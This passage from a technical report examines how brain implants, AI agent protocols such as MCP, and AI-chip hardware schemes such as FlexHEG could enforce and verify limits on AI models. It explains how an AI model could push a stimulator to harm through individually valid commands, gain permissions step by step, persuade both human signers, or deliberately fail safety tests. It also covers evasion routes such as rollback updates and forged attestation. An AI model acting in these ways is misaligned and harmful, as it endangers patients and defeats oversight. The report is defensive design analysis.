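The implant then compares 2.6 mA with the range the clinician has set for the patient. This check catches attacks as well as mistakes, such as a model dropping a decimal point and requesting 26 mA. A built-in cap on charge would catch only errors large enough to risk damaging tissue.

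A rate limit restricts how often commands may arrive. Without one, a model could make thousands of permitted changes before anybody noticed, and an intruder could drain the battery by making the implant check signatures. The implant should therefore count incoming messages toward the limit before verifying them. However, an intruder can then use up the limit with junk messages and temporarily block genuine commands.

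Logging helps a clinician who finds a wrong setting work out whether the model, an intruder or a fault caused it, although it does not stop any command when it is sent. The log should record the sender, value and outcome of every command, including those the implant refused. Each entry can also contain a digest of the previous entry, which is a short code that changes if that entry's data changes. If someone removes an entry from the middle of the log, the digest in the next entry will no longer match the entry before it.

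Finally, if any check fails or can't be completed, the implant must refuse the command and keep its current setting. A device may break this rule by accepting an older, unprotected type of message so that it works with phones that still use it. An intruder can then pose as one of those phones and bypass every other check.

### Permissions, second signatures and updates

These checks achieve little if the permission behind them is too broad. A narrow permission for this model might let it set the current on one contact, between 2.0 and 3.0 mA, in steps of at most 0.2 mA, for one week. Someone who stole a copy could do little with it, and only until it expired. Expiry also helps when a clinician withdraws a permission early, since an implant that is out of contact can't receive the withdrawal. However, expiry requires a clock that an intruder can't set back. A maker who doubts the clock can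 make the permission expire after a fixed number of commands instead.

For more dangerous changes, such as raising the patient's upper limit, the implant can require both the clinician and the patient to sign exactly the same text, so that one stolen login is not enough. The two people need separate devices, because malware on a shared phone could sign for both. Each device should also display the value it is about to sign. Otherwise, the screen could show 2.6 mA while the signature covered 6.2 mA. These measures don't help if neither person understands the change, or if an AI model has persuaded both of them to sign.

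A software update can rewrite all the rules above, so the implant must verify the source of every update. The maker signs a digest of the new software, and the implant checks the signature before installing anything. Schroder and colleagues also want the implant to be able to return to a stable version if an update goes wrong. This is sensible, but it could let an intruder exploit a known flaw in an old version by reinstalling it, because that version still has the maker's valid signature. The usual defence is a version counter that only goes up, and the implant rejects any version below it. To keep recovery possible, the implant can hold the old version in reserve and advance the counter only once the new one has run properly for some days.

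The maker's signing key is the most valuable secret in the system, because whoever has it can install software on every implant the maker has sold. Requiring a second signature from an outside reviewer would reduce this risk and offer some protection against the maker sending an update it should not. Because an implant may run for 12 to 15 years, it must be able to accept replacement keys, and somebody must take over the keys if the maker closes.

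### Encryption, now and after quantum computers

Schroder and colleagues go too far in describing the seven designs without encryption in the 2020 survey as leading products on the market. Three are from companies (Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink), and the other four carry the names of researchers or research projects. The survey's table lists encryption as one of several tasks a design supports, alongside others such as compression and seizure prediction, so it is weak evidence about whether a finished product encrypts its radio link. The Neuralink entry predates the company's first human implant.

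Schroder and colleagues blame limited power for the lack of encryption. HALO, the eighth design, showed that a processor could encrypt data and stay within the 15 mW safety limit. Their paper makes four main recommendations:

- **Updates:** makers should deliver software without surgery, check that it is intact at download, transfer and installation, and tell patients when the next update is due.
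- **Logins:** devices should have the separate viewing and editing logins described earlier, which patients can reset.
- **Connections:** patients should be able to switch the wireless link off and remove devices they no longer trust.
- **Encryption:** devices should encrypt all data in transit, while encryption of data stored in the implant can be optional if it has no physical port.

The third recommendation is the weakest against an AI adversary because Schroder and colleagues suggest that the patient could control the link from a phone, and the same phone may be running the model. The fourth leaves stored recordings readable to anyone who obtains the implant after its removal, which matters more as decoders improve.

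Progress since the 2020 survey has been uneven. US law now requires makers to submit cybersecurity information when they apply to sell a new device. Newer versions of Bluetooth use less energy, which makes continuous encryption and frequent key changes more practical on a small battery. But Bagley and colleagues, writing in July 2026, report that commercial headsets still commonly lack signed software and related protections. They also find no complete security standard for BCI data comparable to TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. They think the problem is that makers use existing cryptography inconsistently. These findings do not establish whether current implants from the three companies encrypt their links.

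A powerful enough quantum computer could also break the methods many devices use to agree on a secret key, so an adversary could store encrypted recordings now and read them once such a computer exists. Bagley and colleagues argue that developers should treat data as only temporarily secret unless it has post-quantum encryption, which resists such attacks. NIST, the American standards institute, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The Signal Foundation, which runs a messaging service, has since developed a post-quantum protocol and had it formally verified. Bagley and colleagues expect some BCIs could use it directly.

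Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can forge one until a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists. But an implant fitted in 2026 may still be running in 2041, and if it relies on an older type of signature, an attacker might by then be able to forge the maker's approval of an update. Post-quantum keys and signatures are longer and take more energy to transmit. This should be tolerable for a device that exchanges keys once and then streams data for hours, but less so for one that sends many short, separately signed messages.

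### Filtering what leaves the brain

Encryption keeps recordings from outsiders, but the AI model at the other end still receives them in full. A privacy filter in the implant or phone would extract the features an application needs and discard the rest. A cursor, for example, needs only a horizontal and a vertical speed, which is far less data than the raw recording contains. Bagley and colleagues point to at least one formal protocol for obscuring selected parts of a BCI's output. They describe other BCI-specific defences, including command filters and data-flow controls, as research prototypes.

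A smaller stream of data is not necessarily less revealing. Bagley and colleagues consider decoded output the easiest form of neural data to exploit, because its meaning is already clear. A filter that releases only the words a person is trying to say still exposes this kind of data.

The features an application needs can also reveal more than its purpose requires. Researchers have identified individuals from brain scans taken during different mental tasks, from electrical activity recorded through the scalp, and from the muscle signals that control some artificial hands. Those muscle signals remain recognisable for days. The same data moves the fingers and identifies the user, so a filter can't simply remove the identifying data and keep the rest. In another experiment that Bagley and colleagues cite, researchers extracted private information such as a PIN using only access to a person's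 brain responses and control over what the person saw. An application that spells words by detecting the brain's response to letters on a screen needs much the same access.

Most of this evidence comes from scanners, headsets and muscle sensors. Implants record from a smaller area in finer detail, so the results may not carry over exactly. If they do, users have no remedy after a leak, because they can't change a neural signature the way they can change a password.

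Differential privacy takes a mathematical approach. It adds random noise to whatever a system releases, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

M is the procedure that adds the noise, and ε (epsilon) measures the loss of privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of a result by at most 11%. At ε = 1, it can multiply that probability by up to 2.7. The losses add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 may bring the total to 1. The operator therefore sets a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and stops releasing data when the limit is reached.

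Differential privacy adds noise to protect against reconstruction attacks, in which many harmless-looking requests together reveal something private. Bagley and colleagues know of no published reconstruction attack on neural data but regard such attacks as inevitable. They recommend differential privacy for training decoders on data from many users, although the decoder then needs more data to perform as well. The method is much less suited to one user's live commands, because an application that moves a cursor has to tell "left" from "right", and noise strong enough to hide the difference would make the cursor useless.

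### The protocol that AI agents use

AI agents increasingly reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its main development kits get almost half a billion downloads a month, according to the 28 July 2026 announcement of a new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer puts a tool, such as a calendar or a database, behind an MCP server, and a program called a client sends the agent's requests to the server. An implant's maker could put a stimulator's settings behind a server in the same way.

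The new version has detailed rules on authorisation, but developers don't have to use them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the mechanism optional. It also advises against using it when client and server communicate directly on the same machine, where the server should take login details from its surroundings instead. When developers do use it over a network, the client presents a token, which is a string of characters that represents a permission. The seven checks then fare as follows:

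| Check | Position under the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every request must carry a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers |
| Authorisation | Clients should ask only for the permissions they need, but the developer decides how narrow these are |
| Freshness | Servers must reject expired tokens, but short lifetimes are only a recommendation |
| Permitted range | The developer decides which values to accept |
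| Rate limit | The operator sets it, and each request names its tool in a header so that a gateway can count calls |
| Logging | The developer decides what to record |
| Refusal | Standard error codes cover invalid tokens and missing permissions |

For an implant, the freshness rules are the most worrying. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that a thief with a stolen token can send requests that look legitimate. A broken connection can also cause problems. According to Model Context Protocol's July change list (2026), if the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number. A stimulator that had already raised the current by 0.2 mA could treat the second request as a new command and raise it again. The developer has to prevent this by giving each command a number that stays the same when it is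 resent, or by sending the target current instead of the size of the increase.

A client can also gain permissions over time. When a server refuses a request because the client lacks permission, it should specify which permission is missing. A client acting for a user should then request that permission in addition to those it already has. A person may still have to approve, but a model that starts with permission to view a stimulator's settings could soon request permission to change them.

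A server with broad powers creates a different risk, known as the confused deputy problem. An agent that lacks permission to adjust a stimulator might persuade a hospital server with that permission to do it. The specification forbids servers from passing a client's token on to other services and requires some intermediaries to get the user's consent for each new client. These rules help, but the hospital server still has to check who it is acting for.

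The July version of MCP improves on the previous one in two ways. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, operators had no clean way to authorise one specific call by one agent for one user. Each request now carries the information needed to do so. A server can also pause a call and ask the user to confirm it, which would suit a change to a stimulator, but the developer has to decide which calls to pause. MCP has labels for tools that are read-only or destructive, but they are only hints. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses proposals for more labels, including one to distinguish actions that users can undo from those they can't.

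*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a review of the pre-July version by the NSA, the American intelligence agency, reports that many implementations omit authentication and many log little or nothing. After a user approves a server, its operator can often change what it does without asking again. The agency recommends checking every value against an expected range, signing messages and giving them expiry times. A developer could add all of these protections to an implant's server, but an agent that connects to it has no assurance that the developer did.

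### When every message is valid

A protocol can establish who sent a command and whether they were allowed to send it, but not why they sent it. The NSA describes a case on GitHub, where developers store code. Users had given an MCP server blanket access to their accounts, and malicious or compromised tools could use that access to copy material from private projects into public ones without further permission.

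Genuine devices can also send false information. Bagley and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers overrode the brain signals of headset users from about three metres away, without access to the software or data. The researchers took control of three applications, including one that flew a drone. Encryption and signatures would have protected the false signal in the same way as a real one.

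The same kind of harm could happen with a stimulator. Suppose the patient's maximum current is 3.5 mA and the model may raise the current by up to 0.2 mA an hour. Six valid commands could raise it from 2.4 mA to the maximum in an afternoon. The implant would receive the same six commands whether the model was responding to a real worsening of symptoms, misreading a failing electrode or being used by a criminal.

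The most direct response is to narrow the permission. The weekly permission described earlier would stop the model at 3.0 mA, and a stricter one would only let it suggest changes to the clinician. But narrow permissions generate more requests for approval. According to Model Context Protocol's guidance for developers, badly chosen permissions may require frequent action from the user, and people who approve requests all day are likely to stop reading them.

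Another reply is to limit the cumulative effect of commands as well as each one separately. Let b be the clinician's baseline, s₀ the current at the start of the day and s₁, s₂ and so on the settings that follow. For illustration, the implant could enforce two daily rules:

- Distance from the baseline: |sₜ − b| ≤ 0.4 mA for every setting sₜ
- Total movement: |s₁ − s₀| + |s₂ − s₁| + … ≤ 1.0 mA

With a baseline of 2.4 mA, the first rule keeps the current between 2.0 and 2.8 mA. The second caps total movement, which leaves the model five full steps of 0.2 mA and prevents it from swinging between those values all day. These rules suit settings that a remote model sends. An adaptive algorithm inside the implant changes the stimulation too often for a cap on total movement, so it would need a different limit, such as one on charge per hour. A privacy budget is a cumulative limit for read access.

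The implant itself has to count the commands it receives from all agents, because several agents could each stay within their own allowance while their combined changes exceeded what the patient could tolerate. The July version of MCP makes miscounting easier because it no longer keeps track of sessions, and any request can go to any copy of a server. A copy that counted only the commands it had handled would miss the rest.

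Cumulative limits slow an AI model down, which gives the patient or clinician time to notice a problem. They work less well against harm that is hard to notice. A model that withheld relief to discourage a behaviour, as described earlier, would still have five chances a day to do so, and the log would contain only permitted commands. To detect the pattern, someone would have to compare the log with what the patient was doing at the time, which would require collecting even more data about the patient.

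## Could AI chips enforce limits on the AI's side?

An implant that checks every command still can't identify which AI model wrote it or track what happens to a recording after it leaves the patient's head. The chips that run the model are better placed to do both. However, most research on building rules into AI chips aims to let governments and companies check how others train very large models. The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in detail in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Ansari found no working prototype, although Petrie and Aarne mention an early one that monitors a chip's power use, a small part of the design.

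### How FlexHEG would work

A FlexHEG device pairs an AI chip with a guarantee processor, a small computer that checks whether the chip's work complies with a set of rules. A sealed case, called the secure enclosure, protects both from tampering.

The guarantee processor can use evidence such as the AI chip's memory contents, the instructions it receives, its network traffic and its power use. If the work complies with the rules, the guarantee processor signs a certificate saying so, which the chip's owner can show to a regulator without revealing anything else about the model. To catch a chip that reports false results, the guarantee processor can repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip for this.

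Rival companies and governments would have to trust this small computer, so its design would be public. Inspectors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen units. Alternatively, three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could decide by majority vote, so that one with a hidden flaw could not decide anything alone.

A guarantee processor that only monitors can't block anything, so Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The interlock can record this traffic and block anything that breaks the rules, and its designers need to know very little about the AI chip's internals. It could replace the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre. It would also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. For NVIDIA's H100 chip, the estimated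 overhead is about 3% of its computing power for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and 11% for all traffic to and from its memory.

A cap on the number of operations that go into one AI model shows how the parts work together. Each interlock counts its own chip's operations and sends the count along with any data the chip passes on. The receiving interlock records the count in a list that has a separate entry for every chip. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. Chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, whereas separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

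A developer might try to avoid the cap by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones, each starting from the results of the last. The interlocks could prevent this by blocking outside data until an auditor has approved it or some months have passed. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, the delays alone would add more than two years to a training run of 10²⁷ operations.

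These limits depend on the secure enclosure, because anyone who can open the device can try to disconnect the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use if inspectors can visit. Enforcing a rule about future use requires an enclosure that responds to tampering. A conducting mesh in its walls changes its electrical properties when something breaks through, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. The device then erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign certificates or decrypt data. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a burst of stored charge. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

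Heat makes such an enclosure difficult to build. A leading AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat through the walls without leaving a way in for an intruder. Chips also break down, and an enclosure around a whole rack is more likely to contain something that needs repair than one around a single chip. The rack enclosure is quicker to design, but an intruder who defeats it reaches every chip inside. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices held the top grade in the American standard for enclosures of this type. Nobody had publicly broken them, but they protect much smaller processors than AI chips. States can probably defeat even the best enclosures. Nobody has a good estimate of what defeating each device would cost, which matters especially to an attacker who has to open thousands.

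Rules in permanent circuitry would soon be out of date, so FlexHEG keeps them in software that authorised parties can update. The device accepts an update only if at least a set number of named parties have signed it. If five of seven must sign, for example, any three could block a new rule. The parties could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. An owner might decline to install a stricter rule, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could stop the chip unless updates are installed at regular intervals, such as every three months.

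### What its designers have not solved

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining work into four research projects:

| Project | What is missing | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | A tamper-evident case that fits existing data centres and allows for repairs | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | An open design that outsiders can check, and an assessment of existing parts that might serve | 12–44 person-years |
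| Record of the work | A language for describing what many chips did together, and a way to verify the description | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks | Programs that decide from the record whether the chips obeyed a rule | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

Altogether this comes to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, with a suggested budget of $10 million to $100 million. The largest AI data centres cost billions, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

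Recording the chips' work looks like the hardest part. In the most promising version, the developer's system declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor verifies a sample. But 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte of declarations every second, too much for each device to store, so the devices would have to share the analysis. Verification also relies on reading the AI chip's memory through other components, which an attacker may have altered. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify the whole record if those readings were false but the network traffic was genuine. They also want better information on how often AI chips need maintenance and the exact timing of instructions and memory changes.

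The final step is to interpret the record. Counting operations should be fairly easy if the record is accurate. Checking whether a developer ran its safety tests properly is harder, and Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests a model cannot deliberately fail is an open problem.

They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. The original aim was to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now seems very unlikely because the full design still has no prototype.

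### Licences, connections and location

Simpler mechanisms could arrive sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

An operating licence is a signed message that allows a particular chip to run until a set date or for a set amount of work. When the licence expires, the chip stops until its owner supplies a new licence. This can arrive by any channel, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Petrie and Aarne think existing chips might be able to enforce licences with new firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer signs. This would need the manufacturer's help and would not fully resist physical attacks. An owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for up to three months, but one-day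 licences would make every data centre depend on the issuer's cooperation every day.

A licence is an imprecise way to protect a brain implant, because it stops the whole chip, not just the work that affects a patient. If a patient's speech decoder ran on that chip, an expired licence would leave the patient unable to speak until a simpler decoder in the paired computer took over.

Chips can also limit which other chips they work with. Each chip encrypts its output with a fresh key and shares the key only with approved partners. A rule could cap the number of partners, which would hinder the training of the largest models. O'Gara and colleagues cite the example of a leading developer that uses more than 100,000 chips. A model that decodes speech or tunes a stimulator could probably run on a single chip, so the cap would hardly affect it.

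A location check makes use of the limited speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel there and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round trip ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, assuming the signal travels through fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per ms, so a cautious inspector would use the larger distance in the last column.

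| Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The chip will usually be much closer than the maximum distance, because cables take detours and the signature takes time to compute. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the fibre estimate. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply but cannot make it seem closer, so the method suits a regulator who wants evidence that a chip is still in an approved country. If the server is in Singapore, a 10 ms reply rules out mainland China even if the signals travelled at radio speed. It does not rule out Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but replies to several servers can narrow the area.

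The measurement locates the secret key rather than the chip, so it is worthless if somebody has copied the key. It also can't show whose brain is at the other end of a connection. The model that adjusts a patient's stimulator might run in an approved data centre while the person giving it instructions is in another country.

### What NVIDIA has put into use

NVIDIA already offers a limited form of chip verification through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre chips. The company introduced it in 2025 as optional software that customers install on their own servers. It reports power use, temperature, faults and configuration, but cannot change how a chip works. In its early announcement, NVIDIA said its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

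The service includes attestation, which NVIDIA explains in a technical post. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and the software sends them to a remote service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

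On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make the service compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. The announcement followed new American rules meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that he would gladly install the tool if it helped them get approval, but worried that the rules might vilify a whole region.

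NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. One leading AI developer might use about that many, so most of the world's AI chips are probably outside the service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) also points out that the number doesn't show how well the service detects smuggling.

It is unclear how NVIDIA will determine a chip's location. Before the release, TRT World reported that an NVIDIA official had said the software would estimate location from communication delays with the company's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes a delay-based method, but NVIDIA's technical post does not mention one. According to TecnoAndroid, the company has not given a start date for the requirement or the exact method for audits. TechRadar's *Buying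 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties either.

Fleet Intelligence can therefore show on a dashboard that a chip has failed the check, but it can't stop the chip. A stimulator connected to that chip would keep receiving commands.

### From the chip to the brain

Even a full FlexHEG device could not determine what an output would do in a patient. Suppose a model sends the command "set the current to 2.6 mA". The interlock might be able to read the number, unless the operator had already encrypted it for the patient's phone. But it would have no information about whether 2.6 mA was safe for this patient, or whether the command was going to a patient at all. The rules that Petrie and Aarne discuss concern properties of the computation itself, such as how many operations it used or whether it trained a model in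 a particular way.

Petrie and colleagues come closest to this problem in a passage on military drones. A FlexHEG chip inside a drone could verify what limits programmers had placed on the drone's behaviour. But they call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody could swap the chip during a conflict. A brain implant has a similar weakness, because a chip could correctly attest that it was running an approved model while the implant took its commands from a different chip.

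One way to close this gap would be for the implant to demand proof with every command. The arrangement below is an inference from how FlexHEG and implants work, and does not come from a published proposal:

1. The implant sends a random number to the AI chip.
2. The guarantee processor signs a single message containing the random number, the implant's identity, the command and a digest of the software that produced it.
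3. The implant checks the signature and compares the digest with a short list of approved software.
4. The implant applies its own limits on range, rate and cumulative change.

The command and the digest need to be in the same signed message. If they were separate, an operator could attest to an approved model and then send a command from a different one. The implant would also have to sign its recordings. Otherwise, the operator could feed false brain data to the approved model and obtain a harmful command with a valid signature.

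With this link, an intruder who had stolen the model's login could not use it from an ordinary computer, and an AI company could not quietly replace the approved model with an untested one. The implant would still need its own limits, because the approved model could make mistakes. Each new command would also require an exchange of messages with the data centre, which is acceptable for a setting that changes a few times a day but too slow for closed-loop stimulation. The link would protect only the routes that require it. If a clinician typed a model's suggestion into the usual programming computer, the implant would receive it as the clinician's own command.

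Maintaining the list of approved software would also be a burden, because somebody would have to approve each new version of a model. AI companies update their models every few months, far more often than surgeons replace implants. Whoever controlled the list could also decide which company's model a patient could use. The proof also depends on the chip's attestation, and researchers have found serious flaws in TEEs.

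Limits in AI chips may be more useful for read access. An implant can refuse a harmful command on its own, but it can't control a recording it has already sent. It could encrypt each recording so that only a chip running an approved decoder could read it, and the decoder could release the words and delete the rest. Petrie and colleagues propose that developers similarly encrypt AI models so that they run only on particular chips with their safeguards in place. Applying this to brain recordings is again an inference.

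The TEEs in some commercial AI chips might be enough for a basic version, without FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its TEE was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. The commercial obstacle may be greater than the technical one, because Neuralink trains its models on tens of thousands of hours of participants' recordings, and a decoder that deleted everything after use would leave no new recordings for training.

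### Old chips and small models

The argument for limits in AI chips is strongest where the danger comes from very large models. O'Gara and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because nobody can copy a chip over the internet and a few companies dominate the supply. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for them would have little effect on anyone else. Reliable location checks could also reduce the need to extend export bans to more countries. Since new hardware takes years to develop, researchers have to start before governments know which rules they will want. Petrie and colleagues add that rival states are unlikely to agree on an inspector they all trust, and that a device with a fully public design could do the inspector's job.

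One objection is that rules built into new chips don't affect old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Old chips would remain good enough for smaller models long after that. An implant that required attestation for write access would avoid the problem, because a chip without the mechanism could not produce the necessary signature. The objection still applies to read access, since anyone with a leaked recording could analyse it on an old chip.

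Small models are a more serious difficulty, because a model that runs on a phone or laptop doesn't need a data-centre chip. Much of the software around brain implants doesn't need one either. The adaptive algorithm for Parkinson's disease runs inside the implant, and a decoder may run on the paired phone or computer. Chip rules would cover only 0.00025% of the world's chips, which makes them seem well targeted but also means that almost every chip would fall outside them.

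O'Gara and colleagues accept this limit because they consider the most capable models the greatest threat to public safety. Petrie and colleagues also list FlexHEG's restriction to frontier AI as one of its limitations. Accepting the limit is reasonable if the concern is help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where more capable models can do more damage. But the danger to a patient depends much more on access to the device than on the size of the model, because a simple program with a clinician's login could set a stimulator to a harmful level. Many phones have their own TEEs, and an implant could request attestation from them, but it would then rely on the security of an ordinary phone, which has no guarantee processor or sealed enclosure.

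Another objection is that the people who control the rules could misuse them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments spy on their citizens. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, and NVIDIA firmly denies that they could. Requiring several signatures for an update reduces the risk that one government could shut down another country's chips, but does not help if enough signatories agree to the shutdown.

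Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing chip owners a minimum level of service that no later update could take away, though nobody could then fix a security flaw in that minimum without the owners' cooperation. Such a guarantee could keep a patient's speech decoder running during a dispute between the parties that hold the keys. But it would have to be narrow, or developers could disguise other work as a medical decoder.

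## How could an outsider verify that a limit is in place?

Suppose a maker tells a regulator that no command can make its stimulator deliver more than 1.8 µC in a single pulse. The regulator can't settle the matter by querying the implant, because software that ignored the ceiling could still report that the ceiling was there. The maker's statement also combines four claims that need different evidence:

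| Claim | What would make it false | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design: the design contains the limit | The maker left the ceiling out or got it wrong | A public design, a formal proof |
| Manufacture: the part matches the design | A factory added or replaced circuitry | Microscope images of sampled chips |
| Integrity: nobody has altered the part since | Someone replaced the software or opened the case | Attestation, seals, inspection |
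| Completeness: no other route avoids the limit | A service mode, a second output circuit, an undeclared chip | A list of every route, outside monitoring, whistleblowers |

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Bagley and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, added monitoring hardware and resealed the boxes. An inspector at the factory would have found nothing wrong. They also describe a contactless access card with a backdoor built into its hardware. An intact seal on that card would have shown that nobody had altered it, but the backdoor would still have been there.

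### Attestation, from the factory to the decision

Attestation mainly addresses integrity. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define its standard roles for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The attester is the chip that has to prove its state. The verifier judges the proof, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. One of their examples is dangerous industrial equipment that accepts commands only from devices that pass. An implant that demanded proof with every command, as suggested earlier, would be a relying party too, with an AI chip as the attester. The process has six steps:

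1. The factory gives the chip a secret key. NVIDIA fuses keys into its H100 during manufacture, as Ansari reports. The maker also signs a certificate that links the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. The chip measures its software as it starts. Code in permanent memory computes a digest of the next program before running it, that program does the same for the one after it, and so on. No program may change the digest that an earlier one took of it.
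3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the digests and the random number together, which rules out a replay.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number. It then compares each digest with a reference value, which is the digest that approved software should produce.
6. The relying party receives the result and applies its own rules.

The result can be detailed. For example, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has separate entries for whether the random number matched and whether the digests matched the reference values. A small implant could not easily do all this checking itself, and the working group's drafts in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* call it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do so. With a separate verifier, the implant only has to check one signature.

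A valid answer proves that something with the chip's secret key signed those digests after the verifier sent its number. Any further conclusion depends on assumptions. One is that nobody has copied the key, but researchers have forged attestations. Another is that the code in permanent memory is trustworthy, since nothing measures it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that inspectors may have to examine that memory under a microscope.

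The software must also stay the same after the chip has measured it. Baker and colleagues propose checking this with randomly timed requests, or with a secure counter that reveals when someone has swapped the software. Finally, the reference values must belong to software that contains the limit. If the approved version has a flaw, every chip running it will still pass the check.

Attestation reveals much less about circuits than about software. A digest of an implant's software can't show whether the implant's output stage has a ceiling. The certificate can identify the model of implant, but the regulator must then trust the maker about what that model contains. Attestation of NVIDIA's chips also relies on the maker, which installs the keys, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service, so a pass is of limited use to anyone who distrusts NVIDIA.

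### Open designs and formal proof

A maker can support the design claim by publishing the design. If the maker refuses, Baker and colleagues suggest using a designer and factory that the inspector trusts, or letting the inspector run checks on the design without taking a copy. They also warn that a published security circuit could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the parts it should control. An inspector therefore needs to see enough of the surrounding design to trace the circuit's connections.

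Reading a design also becomes unreliable as the design grows. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and even after decades of public scrutiny, people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Formal proof is a stronger check for small systems. Developers write a precise specification, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code follows it in every possible case.

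The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate and controls their access to memory. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. For some processors, further proofs show that the compiled program matches the C code and that one application can't change or read another's data without permission.

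An implant could run an adaptive stimulation algorithm in one compartment and the program that enforces the patient's limits in another. Even if the algorithm contained malicious code, the proof would rule out its overwriting the limits, provided the developer had not given it write access to them. However, the proof leaves out several things, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists in full. The most relevant to an implant are:

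- **Hardware:** the processor must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Low-level code:** about 340 lines on ARM processors, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware, must be correct.
- **Start-up code:** about 1,200 lines must load the kernel properly.
- **Direct memory access:** no other component may overwrite the kernel's memory. An implant's radio might be able to do this if its driver misbehaved.
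- **Timing:** the proof of secrecy doesn't cover information that leaks through how long operations take.

The seL4 project reports that, in more than 15 years of testing and use, it has found no functional errors in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code but has found small defects in every category of unverified kernel code. This is the project's own account, but an outside test of CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, had a similar result. Researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. By early 2011 they had not succeeded, although they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

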